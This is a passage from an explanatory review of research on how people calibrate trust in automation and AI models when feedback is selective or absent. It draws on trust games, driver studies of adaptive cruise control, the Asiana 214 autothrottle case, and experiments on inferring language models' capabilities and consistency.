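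The chapter reports that the bias vanished, but the original abstract reports only that cynicism was reduced. According to Dean, estimates in the group with full feedback rose to 71 per cent, closing about two thirds of the gap. Participants in that group sent their money 70.1 per cent of the time.

The initial pessimism is well established. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that roughly three quarters of people in such games are trustworthy, and that participants underestimate this by 20 to 30 per cent. They found the same bias in all 51 seminars they held with senior managers of an international bank.

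It is less obvious why people who got feedback after trusting someone failed to learn from it. Suppose a participant trusts 35 of the 56 people, and 28 of those 35 share the money. The participant has seen the true rate, 80 per cent, and could apply it to everybody. But if they assume that the 21 people they turned down would all have kept the money, they will estimate that only 28 of the 56, or 50 per cent, are trustworthy. Missing feedback therefore keeps people's estimates too low only if they assume that those they turned down were less trustworthy than those they trusted.

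### How people fill in what they did not see

Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, studied how people store experience when they see only some of the outcomes. They found that people reconstructed experience from their general knowledge of the task and did not just record the outcomes they had observed.

*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) tested whether people who don't see the outcome of a case store it in memory with the outcome they think most likely. It used a model of memory in which people judge a new case by its similarity to stored cases. In some of its three experiments, feedback depended on the person's decision, and in others it depended on the outcome. The results supported the idea.

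This leads to a different prediction than Gao and Lee's model does. In their model, when an operator thinks a switched-off controller would fail, the bad experience fades, and an operator who was optimistic at first eventually tries the controller again. If the operator instead counts each unseen shift as one more probable failure, then the longer the controller stays off, the more certain the operator would become that it would fail, and the less likely they would be to use it again. Nobody seems to have tested these two predictions against each other with automation.

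People don't always do worse by filling in outcomes they didn't see. Elwin and colleagues found that people performed no worse after learning from selective and biased feedback. If an employer rejected an applicant for good reasons, the applicant probably would have done badly, so guessing the likely outcome is often better than leaving the case out.

In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) found that people who received feedback only after positive decisions performed slightly worse after 300 learning trials than people who received it every time. Participants made decisions from several cues, as an employer does when hiring. The size of the difference depended on the proportion of positive cases, which was 20, 50 or 80 per cent in different conditions.

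When 50 or 80 per cent of cases were positive, participants who got feedback only after positive decisions showed the bias by making fewer of them than participants who got feedback after every decision. When only 20 per cent were positive, both groups ended up making positive decisions at about the same rate, but those with partial feedback took longer to reach it. Based on simulations, Stewart and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident about decisions on which they get no feedback.

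These findings are easier to reconcile with the trust game if telling better cases from worse ones is distinguished from estimating how many are good. A person can learn which applicants are better than others and still reject too many. In the trust game, where 80 per cent of people were trustworthy, participants' estimates of the overall rate were far off. For an overseer, this would mean that selective feedback does the most harm when the system would have succeeded at most of the tasks it was never given, and little harm when it would have failed at most of them.

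### Whether the same holds for machines

Evidence about trust between people does not necessarily apply to automation. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. Some could hand the pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was another operator but was actually the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants knew they were delegating to a machine. When they thought they were delegating to a person, their decision also depended on how trustworthy they believed they seemed to others.

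Part of the pessimism in the trust game may come from a fear of being cheated, which people have no reason to feel about a pump controller. But people can fill in unseen outcomes without that fear, and Stewart and colleagues found signs of this in a task that involved no trust between people. The habit should therefore apply to automation, though the initial bias may be weaker.

No experiment appears to have tested this directly by giving some users of an automated system feedback on every case and others feedback only when they relied on it. In the closest recent work, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues gave participants in a simulated medical X-ray task perfect support, then imperfect support, then perfect support again, which is the sequence of fault and repair needed to test the theory. But they varied whether the support was described as an AI, an expert or a novice, rather than when participants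 received feedback. Strickland et al. (2024) discuss models in which people learn how reliable automation is by observing whether each automated decision was correct, so these models have no input while the system is idle.

In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received feedback showing the correct answers, and their response to an AI assistant's advice came to reflect the assistant's reliability. In the second experiment, they received no such feedback. By the final trials, whether the assistant was helpful made no difference to how often it persuaded them or how far it shifted their confidence.

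Two studies of advice found that people can tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's 2000 study, participants estimated dates, such as when a constitution was signed. They could check the advice against what they remembered, and they saw how wide a range each adviser gave. In Pescetelli and Yeung's 2021 study, people judged an adviser by how confident the adviser was when the two of them agreed. So people can judge advisers to some extent without feedback if they know something about the subject or the adviser signals its own uncertainty, but a machine that has produced no output gives them no answer to check and no sign of its uncertainty.

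For AI advice on high-stakes decisions, the best analysis of selective feedback is mathematical. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a decision-maker, such as a doctor, who supervises a machine that recommends whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only after deciding to act. That gives four cases:

| Machine recommends | Doctor decides | What the doctor learns about the machine |
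|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Whether it was right |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | Whether it was right |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing |

In Gao and Lee's model, people get evidence about the automation by relying on it. But a doctor can follow a machine's advice and learn nothing about the machine, or overrule it and find out that it was right, depending on whether the decision leads to a test.

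De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that such a doctor may never find out whether the machine is better. Under some conditions, the doctor keeps overruling the machine regularly but never ignores it completely. Under others, the doctor may end up wrongly convinced that the machine is better. Researchers often attribute overruling to *algorithm aversion*, a general mistrust of machines. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, the business school where De Véricourt and Gurkan work, stresses that the same behaviour can arise because the job hides the machine's results.

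The model assumes that a decision not to act never produces evidence. In medicine, a missed tumour may become apparent months later, and a hospital that traced such cases back to the machine's recommendations would weaken the effect. Until then, the doctor would still have an outdated view of the machine.

### Drivers and the limits they have not met

Drivers often use a system every day without seeing how it behaves in the situations where it fails. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it behind a slower vehicle, but it does not steer, and it may miss motorcycles or stopped cars. Someone who has used it for months in ordinary traffic may have no more first-hand evidence of how it responds to a motorcycle at the edge of the lane than a person who has never switched it on.

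Experience corrects many mistaken ideas about such systems. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies, including Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which drivers' mental models became more realistic with use, whatever they had believed at first.

The correction is weaker for limitations that drivers do not encounter. Beggiato and Krems found that limitations drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. In a 2015 study by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their understanding improved steeply in the first session and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 115 miles. It did not decline later, but the drivers seemed less aware of limitations they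 had not observed.

In a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Carney and colleagues recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and analysed the answers of 37. The participants drove their own cars on their usual roads and took the same test six times over about six months. The test had 20 true-or-false statements, with a confidence rating for each answer, and three scenarios in which the drivers had to describe what the car would do. Eight of the 23 items were about what the system does and 15 were about its limitations.

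| Week | Correct on functions (%) | Correct on limitations (%) | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5 | 57.5 | 70.6 |
| 2 | 88.5 | 60.0 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 90.2 | 64.5 | 79.4 |
| 8 | 87.5 | 65.6 | 80.2 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 64.3 | 82.5 |
| 24 | 87.8 | 65.9 | 84.1 |

The new owners knew what the system did almost from the start, and six months of driving did not add to that knowledge. Their score on limitations rose by 8.4 points, little more than one extra item out of 15, and the rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Nearly all of it came in the first month. Their confidence kept rising throughout the six months, and that increase was clearly significant.

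The confidence percentages and the scores are on different scales. Carney and colleagues averaged ratings from 1 to 4 and divided by 4, so a driver with no confidence in any answer would still have a confidence of 25 per cent. A confidence of 84 per cent therefore doesn't mean that drivers expected to get 84 per cent of the answers right. The table does show that confidence kept growing after knowledge had stopped.

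Individual drivers differed widely from the averages. Carney and colleagues sorted the 37 by their final scores and their final confidence. Eighteen had strong mental models, with average scores of about 90 per cent, and 19 had weak ones. Twelve of the 19 were still confident. These twelve scored 67.0 per cent overall, slightly less than at the start, while their confidence rose by 18.5 points to 89.8 per cent. They were nearly as confident as the ten confident drivers with strong mental models.

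The groups were formed from the final scores, so drivers who happened to do well on the last test were more likely to land in a strong group and appear to have improved. The reverse holds for the weak groups. We therefore can't conclude that half the drivers unlearned something. This objection doesn't affect the finding that 12 of 37 owners were confident and poorly informed after six months of use.

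Drivers' experiences on the road may explain some of these differences. Carney and colleagues cite a study by Novakazi and colleagues that combined driving data from 132 people with interviews of 12. It found that situations that challenged drivers' understanding helped them form a suitable mental model. In focus groups, several owners likewise said that experimenting with the system and running into its limits had helped them most. But Carney and colleagues could not say which experiences had changed their own participants' mental models, or why some had improved and others had not.

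### What experience adds to instruction

Carney and colleagues also compared the owners with two groups from an earlier simulator study. One group had weak mental models and almost no training, and the other had strong mental models and a short but extensive introduction to the system. This is their closest comparison of users with non-users. After six months, the owners knew more than the weak group and less than the strong group. The comparison overstates what training can do, because the earlier study formed its groups by screening as well as training. It also doesn't show how much of the instruction the strong group would have remembered after six months of driving.

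Twenty-seven of the owners then drove in the simulator. In one event, the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle. The simulated cruise control did not respond to the motorcycle and accelerated towards its set speed of 70 miles per hour. The strong group reacted faster than both the owners and the weak group. When the vehicle ahead drifted towards the shoulder and the system lost track of it, the owners reacted about as fast as the strong group, and both were faster than the weak group. At a work zone, the owners did not differ significantly from either group.

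Among the 27 owners alone, test scores did not predict how quickly they reacted. Carney and colleagues think the sample was too small, and they point out that scores and reactions were related in all three events once they added the two earlier groups. But those groups differed in both training and knowledge, so the effects of the two cannot be separated in the combined result. The owners also had no driving test at the start, so it is unknown whether six months of use had made them faster.

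### Functions that stand by until needed

Some automated functions are designed to act only when something goes wrong. A crew can fly hundreds of approaches without ever needing the low-speed protection, and those flights look the same whether or not it would have worked. They therefore give the crew no evidence about the protection, though the crew may well feel that they do.

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its accident report in 2014. The pilot flying, an experienced captain still training on the 777, was making a visual approach, and the aircraft was too high.

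To descend, the pilot selected a mode called flight level change. The altitude set in the system was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle can adjust engine thrust to hold a selected speed, but moving the levers put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the crew noticed the change. They had selected 137 knots, but the speed eventually fell to about 103.

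The 777's autothrottle has a wake-up function that can engage it automatically and add thrust if the aircraft gets too slow, but the function does not work in HOLD mode. The pilot flying told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to stop the speed from falling too low. The NTSB estimated that the function, had it been available, would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident.

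The pilot's belief about the autothrottle was correct for other modes but not for HOLD, which is a failure of functional specificity. Experience with those other modes could have strengthened his belief without ever revealing the exception. The aircraft displayed the word HOLD, but that could help only a pilot who noticed it and knew what the autothrottle would not do in that mode.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes this misunderstanding, along with the crew's mismanagement of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. The crew became aware of the low speed and low path at about 200 feet but did not begin to go around until the aircraft was below 100 feet. The contributing factors the NTSB listed include the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Pilots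 had almost no other way to learn about the exception to the wake-up function before they needed to know it.

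## How do people infer what an AI model can do on tasks they have not seen it attempt?

A user of a general-purpose language model may have seen it attempt a few dozen of the thousands of tasks they could give it, such as summarising a contract, repairing a spreadsheet formula or planning a journey. They have to infer its capability on the rest from its answers to other questions. For those tasks the model is not in use, even in the middle of a conversation. An overseer of a pump controller has less to infer, because the controller does one job and a week of watching shows most of what it does.

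An overall success rate helps less than people might expect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes an AI model that is reliable at scattered points and fills in the gaps between them, like a bridge on pylons whose planks sag most in the middle of long spans. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but 80 per cent of the bridge's length is made up of long spans, so a person walking across is on a span that averages 6.8 metres. Twice as many pylons would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every step would be safer, but 80 per cent of the walk would still be on the longer spans.

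A user who knew which tasks an AI model handles reliably could use it where those tasks are close together and avoid it where they are far apart. Users don't have this knowledge, and Gans shows that acquiring it is slow when tasks vary in many ways or reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks. Real users also have their own ideas about which tasks are related, which affect what they conclude from each answer.

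### From one answer to the next question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, called this inference the *human generalization function*. A person starts with a *prior belief*, the probability they give to the model answering a question correctly. After seeing how the model answers a different question, they revise that probability to a *posterior belief*. The function gives the posterior belief for any pair of questions and any observed answer.

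These beliefs matter because people use a model where they expect it to do well. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions, whereas Vafa and colleagues define *human-deployed performance* as the sum, over all questions, of

(share of use that people give to the question) × (1 if the model answers it correctly, 0 if not)

The first factor depends on what people believe about the model, so a model that answers more questions correctly than another can still score lower in use.

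Their example compares two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B also masters multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying both, a user rightly concludes that A can only do arithmetic but wrongly concludes that B can do all mathematics. The last row of the table assumes that the user has ten questions of each kind.

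| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| What the user gives it | Arithmetic | All three |
| Correct answers in use | 10 of 10 | 20 of 30 |

Model B is at least as good as model A on every question, but its success rate in use is 67 per cent and A's is 100 per cent. B's user gets 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while A's user gets 10 right answers and no wrong ones. B is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If the harm and the good are equal, the two models are equally useful.

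Vafa and colleagues also proved that if one model correctly answers everything another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, some pattern of use would make the weaker model do better. They ran a survey because the proof does not show that people actually use models that way.

In one survey, respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing how a model had answered another question. The survey did not name any models. Its questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, covering subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles, and it collected 18,972 judgments.

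For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change expectations, and used more of these in later rounds. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46 per cent chance that people would revise their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one, which suggests that people react more to errors. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom did not change expectations about arithmetic.

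Some of the inferences people made were wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked one player's position in a puzzle about a football team. Respondents then raised their estimates of how likely it was to solve an almost identical puzzle about another player, but it got that one wrong.

### Did more capable models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models on how well people's beliefs about them matched the models' actual answers. A model scores higher when people think it likely to be right on the questions it gets right and unlikely to be right on those it gets wrong, with the wrong answers weighted by α. Someone for whom errors matter α times as much as right answers should use a model only if they think its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50 per cent when α is 1, and 99 per cent when α is 99. The table shows the scores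 of four of the models at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent but the worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models too widely where mistakes have serious consequences.

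The table does show a reversal, but it is small. At a threshold of 99 per cent, the score almost equals the average probability people would give to a model answering wrongly on the questions it gets wrong. The figures imply that people would give GPT-4 roughly a 62 per cent chance of answering its missed questions correctly, and Alpaca roughly 61 per cent. The comparison uses 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates, not answers from people who had seen these models. The score also averages over each model's own errors, and GPT-4 made fewer. The result therefore suggests that people were no better at spotting GPT-4's weak points than Alpaca's, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 would have done them more harm.

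These models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for systematic behavioural tests of AI agents, still cites the 2024 study to support the claim that people often overestimate what such systems can do. Vafa and colleagues warned that people might generalise differently as they came to understand language models better. They also studied only what people infer from a single answer, while most users have seen many.

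### Judging a machine by what people find hard

People know which tasks are hard for other people, and may assume that the same tasks are hard for AI. This habit, which Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call *human projection* in *Human Learning about AI*, could explain many inferences about what AI can do. They tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of them, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got that problem wrong.

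The 911 participants who predicted the model's performance gave it about a 90 per cent chance of solving the problems that people found easiest and about 65 per cent for the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. How hard people found a problem also affected what participants learned from the model's answer. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations for another hard problem by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest did. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one did.

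People may expect an AI model to resemble humans in the choices it makes, as well as in which tasks are difficult for it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decisions. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether longer experience would correct projection. In each of 60 rounds, 117 participants gave a problem to a person or an AI and learned whether their choice had succeeded. People succeeded on 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones. The AI succeeded on 66 per cent of both, so the best policy was to use people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 per cent of participants ended up choosing it for everything. When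 the experimenters presented it as a "black box", only 15 per cent did.

Participants saw results only for the option they had picked, which could have caused some of this. Someone who always gave easy problems to the AI never saw that people were better at them. But both groups got feedback in the same way, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. The mistake also had little effect on scores. Over 20 final problems, ten of each kind, the best policy would average 14.4 correct answers, and using the AI for everything would average 13.2.

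Projection can also discourage people from using a good system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some wrong answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually right. All the answers were equally useless, but only some were mistakes a person might make. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might make a humanlike mistake by explaining where in the car to install one, or a stranger mistake by recommending a brand of baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 per cent asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the others.

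How well human difficulty predicts a model's performance depends on the task. *SciPredict* (2026) tested language models on predicting the results of scientific experiments and found them more accurate on questions that human experts had judged easier and more feasible to predict. In mathematics and programming, however, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what people judge difficult. An overseer who goes by human difficulty may therefore judge a model reasonably well in one field and badly in another, without knowing in which field the judgment is reliable.

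### Do errors on easy tasks cost a system more use?

If failures on easy tasks lower people's opinion of an AI more than failures on hard ones, they should also make people use it less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this with 577 people in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of increasing or decreasing complexity. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

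Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they paid that price and got the chance. Under this rule, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth.

The average bid fell as the number of errors rose, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a small difference that chance could explain.

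The bids varied surprisingly little even with the number of errors. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen would bid $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents, but the actual drop was 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own prompts, so they had reason to expect a different success rate from the one they had watched.

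Errors on easy diagrams did seem to affect opinions. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell more after these errors than after errors on hard diagrams. In an exploratory analysis of the groups that saw five errors, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less if the errors had been on easy diagrams. The two results don't contradict each other, because Dreyfuss and Raux measured beliefs about mathematics after a single answer, while Anthis and colleagues measured bids after ten attempts with a regular pattern of failure.

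Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reliance on a tool depends partly on how clearly they can see where it fails, not only on whether it fails where a person would. For example, people readily use calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation. In both conditions of their experiment, failures depended on the complexity of the diagram, so the two patterns may have been about equally easy to learn. They propose testing errors that depend on a less obvious feature, such as unusual characters in the labels, and expect these to reduce use more.

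### Beliefs that carry over from one task to another

A model's record on one task may also affect what people expect of it on a different one. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked on three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The assistant was a simulation with scripted answers, which were right 30 per cent of the time when finding grammar errors, 60 per cent when planning travel and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, making 7,200 in all, and the order of the tasks varied between people.

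On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had not delegated, and estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right. This made the simulated AI mode-independent in Gao and Lee's sense, so selective feedback cannot explain participants' errors about it.

Participants carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. If a participant's final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. Suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing that the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, and another finishes the grammar task believing that it is right 45 per cent of the time. Their first estimates for travel planning would differ by 12 to 17 points, even though the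 AI is equally good at travel planning for both.

Some people might give high estimates for everything, which would produce part of this correlation. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when Biswas and colleagues left participants' stated beliefs out of the analysis. That accuracy depended on the task order, which the experimenters had randomized.

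Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of beliefs between tasks as the rational standard. This is too strict for real systems, because a model that keeps failing at grammar may well be weak at related tasks too. In their experiment, however, carrying beliefs over misled participants, who had no way of knowing that they would meet each accuracy level only once. A task at 90 per cent could be followed only by tasks at 30 or 60 per cent, and a task at 30 per cent only by tasks at 60 or 90 per cent.

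Similarly, an earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

People still distinguish between tasks. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) used a general-purpose AI agent for five tasks. On average, they rated their trust in it at 3.10 for drafting emails, compared with 3.85 to 3.95 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. They also wanted much more strongly to approve the agent's actions when it handled email. This may have less to do with the agent's capability than with the fact that a sent email can't be taken back.

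### Learning at half speed

Biswas and colleagues also measured how quickly people learned within a task. Someone with a firm opinion should change it less after one answer than someone who is guessing, so the correct amount of change depends on the person. To find that amount, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong.

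Suppose a participant expects 60 per cent accuracy and says they would go up to 64 after a right answer and down to 54 after a wrong one. This is how someone would reason who had already seen nine answers, 60 per cent of them right. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of imagined earlier answers (nine here), and t counts the answers actually seen in the task.

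Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as this formula requires. Suppose a participant starts the grammar task with a belief of 70 per cent and n = 9, and then sees three right answers in ten. Bayes' rule would lower their belief to 49 per cent. A change about half that size lowers it to just under 60 per cent, about twice the true rate of 30 per cent. Even Bayes' rule would leave this participant 19 points too high, because their starting belief counts as nine imagined answers, almost as many as the ten real ones.

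The estimate of one half may overstate how much people underreact. Many of the answers about hypothetical outcomes were inconsistent, and only 3,430 belief changes passed the strictest checks. Looser checks gave estimates of 0.47 to 0.49. If the answers about hypothetical outcomes were imprecise, the benchmark would be too, which would push the estimate below 1 even for people who updated perfectly.

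When participants' belief in the AI's ability was 10 points higher, their odds of letting it answer were 17 to 20 per cent higher, while those more confident in themselves delegated less. Participants who moved from the picture questions to the grammar task were therefore likely to rely too much on the AI where it was weakest.

### Learning to read a distorted signal

People can also learn quickly, given a clear signal and immediate feedback. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and decided whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. They found out after each of the 50 trials whether they had been correct.

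The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores differed. In one group the scores were reasonably accurate, and an answer was more likely right than wrong if its score was above 50 per cent. That threshold was 75 per cent for the overconfident AI and 25 per cent for the underconfident one. In the last group the scores were reversed, so high confidence indicated a wrong answer.

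| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 (%) | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 86 |
| Overconfident | 55 | 87 |
| Underconfident | 62 | 88 |
| Reversed | 42 | 69 |

Participants learned to correct almost completely for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence. The AI's confidence scores were unusually informative, since someone who interpreted them perfectly would have been right 97 per cent of the time. But nobody told participants the AI's accuracy or the distribution of its scores, and the experiment took only about nine minutes.

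Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to its stated confidence. Both change after each trial in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. At the start, participants typically took a stated confidence of 50 per cent to mean that the AI was about 65 per cent accurate. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose to about 2.8. A participant with these final values would expect the AI to be right half the time when it stated 66 per cent confidence. It was actually right half the time when it stated 75 per cent confidence, so participants still trusted it a little too much.

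Participants who saw reversed confidence scores responded in two ways. In this group, 44 per cent were right on no more than 60 per cent of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups. These low scorers' average w ended close to zero, which means that they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to reverse it. The rest reached an average w of about −2 and treated high confidence as a sign that the AI was likely to be wrong.

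Li and Steyvers did not test what happens when feedback is delayed or absent, or whether the learning transfers to another task. A user who has learned to discount a model's confidence about coloured dots doesn't know whether to discount its confidence about travel plans by the same amount. The user also has no confidence score to correct until the model produces one.

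## Can a model's success be predicted before it runs?

An overseer deciding whether to give a model a task can use four kinds of evidence before the model tries it, though all of them require the model to have run at some point. Developers publish test results, and researchers train separate programs to predict which tasks a model will get right. The model can also estimate its own chance of success, and its internal activity while it reads a question gives some indication of whether its answer will be right.

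| Evidence | Earlier runs it depends on | What has to run for the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | The model's attempts at the test | Nothing |
| Separate predictor | Many attempts, each marked right or wrong | The predictor |
| The model's own statement | None, but only a record of past forecasts shows how far to believe it | The model, to answer a question about the task |
| Internal activity | Many attempts, each marked right or wrong | The model, until it has read the task |

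While a model is switched off, overseers can predict its success only with a test score or a separate predictor, and both describe the model as it was when someone tested it.

### What a test score says about one new task

A benchmark score of 90 per cent is a good estimate of a model's chance of success on a new task if the task resembles a random pick from the benchmark and the overseer uses the model as the testers did. A task on the same subject as the benchmark may not be similar enough. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks that used the same dataset. A model may therefore predict one fact about a group of people well and another badly.

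An average score also doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On single tries, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 per cent.

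Kelly and colleagues started a family from a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if the mistake would look absurd. Models would probably do better on unfiltered easy questions. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception, so an overseer with a text-only task should expect better results than the overall score suggests, and one who needs a model to read a photograph should expect worse.

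A model that is right 97 per cent of the time might fail the same 3 per cent of questions on every try. Anyone who has seen it answer a question correctly could then count on it to do so again. But if its errors are random, it has an 89 per cent chance of getting a given question right four times in a row, and a 54 per cent chance of doing so 20 times in a row.

Real models fall between these extremes. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents that answer questions about land change from satellite images. Each model attempted each of 226 questions three times. The last two columns, calculated from the counts, give the chance that another try at the same question is right.

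| Model | Right three times | Right once or twice | Never right | Right again after a right answer (%) | Right after a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 98 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 | 80 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 | 64 | 25 |

One success by Claude Opus 5.5 is a good predictor of success on its next attempt at the same question. GPT-6 Luna, however, fails more than a third of the time on a question it has just answered correctly, so an overseer who relied on a single successful trial could badly misjudge it. Consistency also varied with the type of question. The six leading models gave mixed results on 13.7 per cent of the questions that involved mapping, but on only 4.6 per cent of those they could answer by computing from recorded variables.

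### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

One success is strong evidence that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task under the conditions of the test. After getting a satellite question wrong, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered it correctly on about a third of further tries. In Humanity's First Exam, the five best models scored 100 per cent when one success in four tries was enough to pass, which suggests that their failures were due more to inconsistency than to inability.

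Testers also decide how much computation a model may use. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved an average of 86.6 per cent of the problems in three mathematics tests on its low reasoning setting and 92.0 per cent on its high one. The higher setting removed two fifths of the failures without any change to the model. Tools can also help, since a model that gets a long multiplication wrong may get it right if it can run code. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can also change with the order of the answer options or the choice between multiple-choice and open questions.

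A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test was more likely to bring that ability out. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. If a model with the ability would show it in 40 per cent of tests, one failure lowers the overseer's estimate that the model has it from 50 to 38 per cent. If a model with the ability would show it in 95 per cent of tests, one failure lowers the estimate to 5 per cent.

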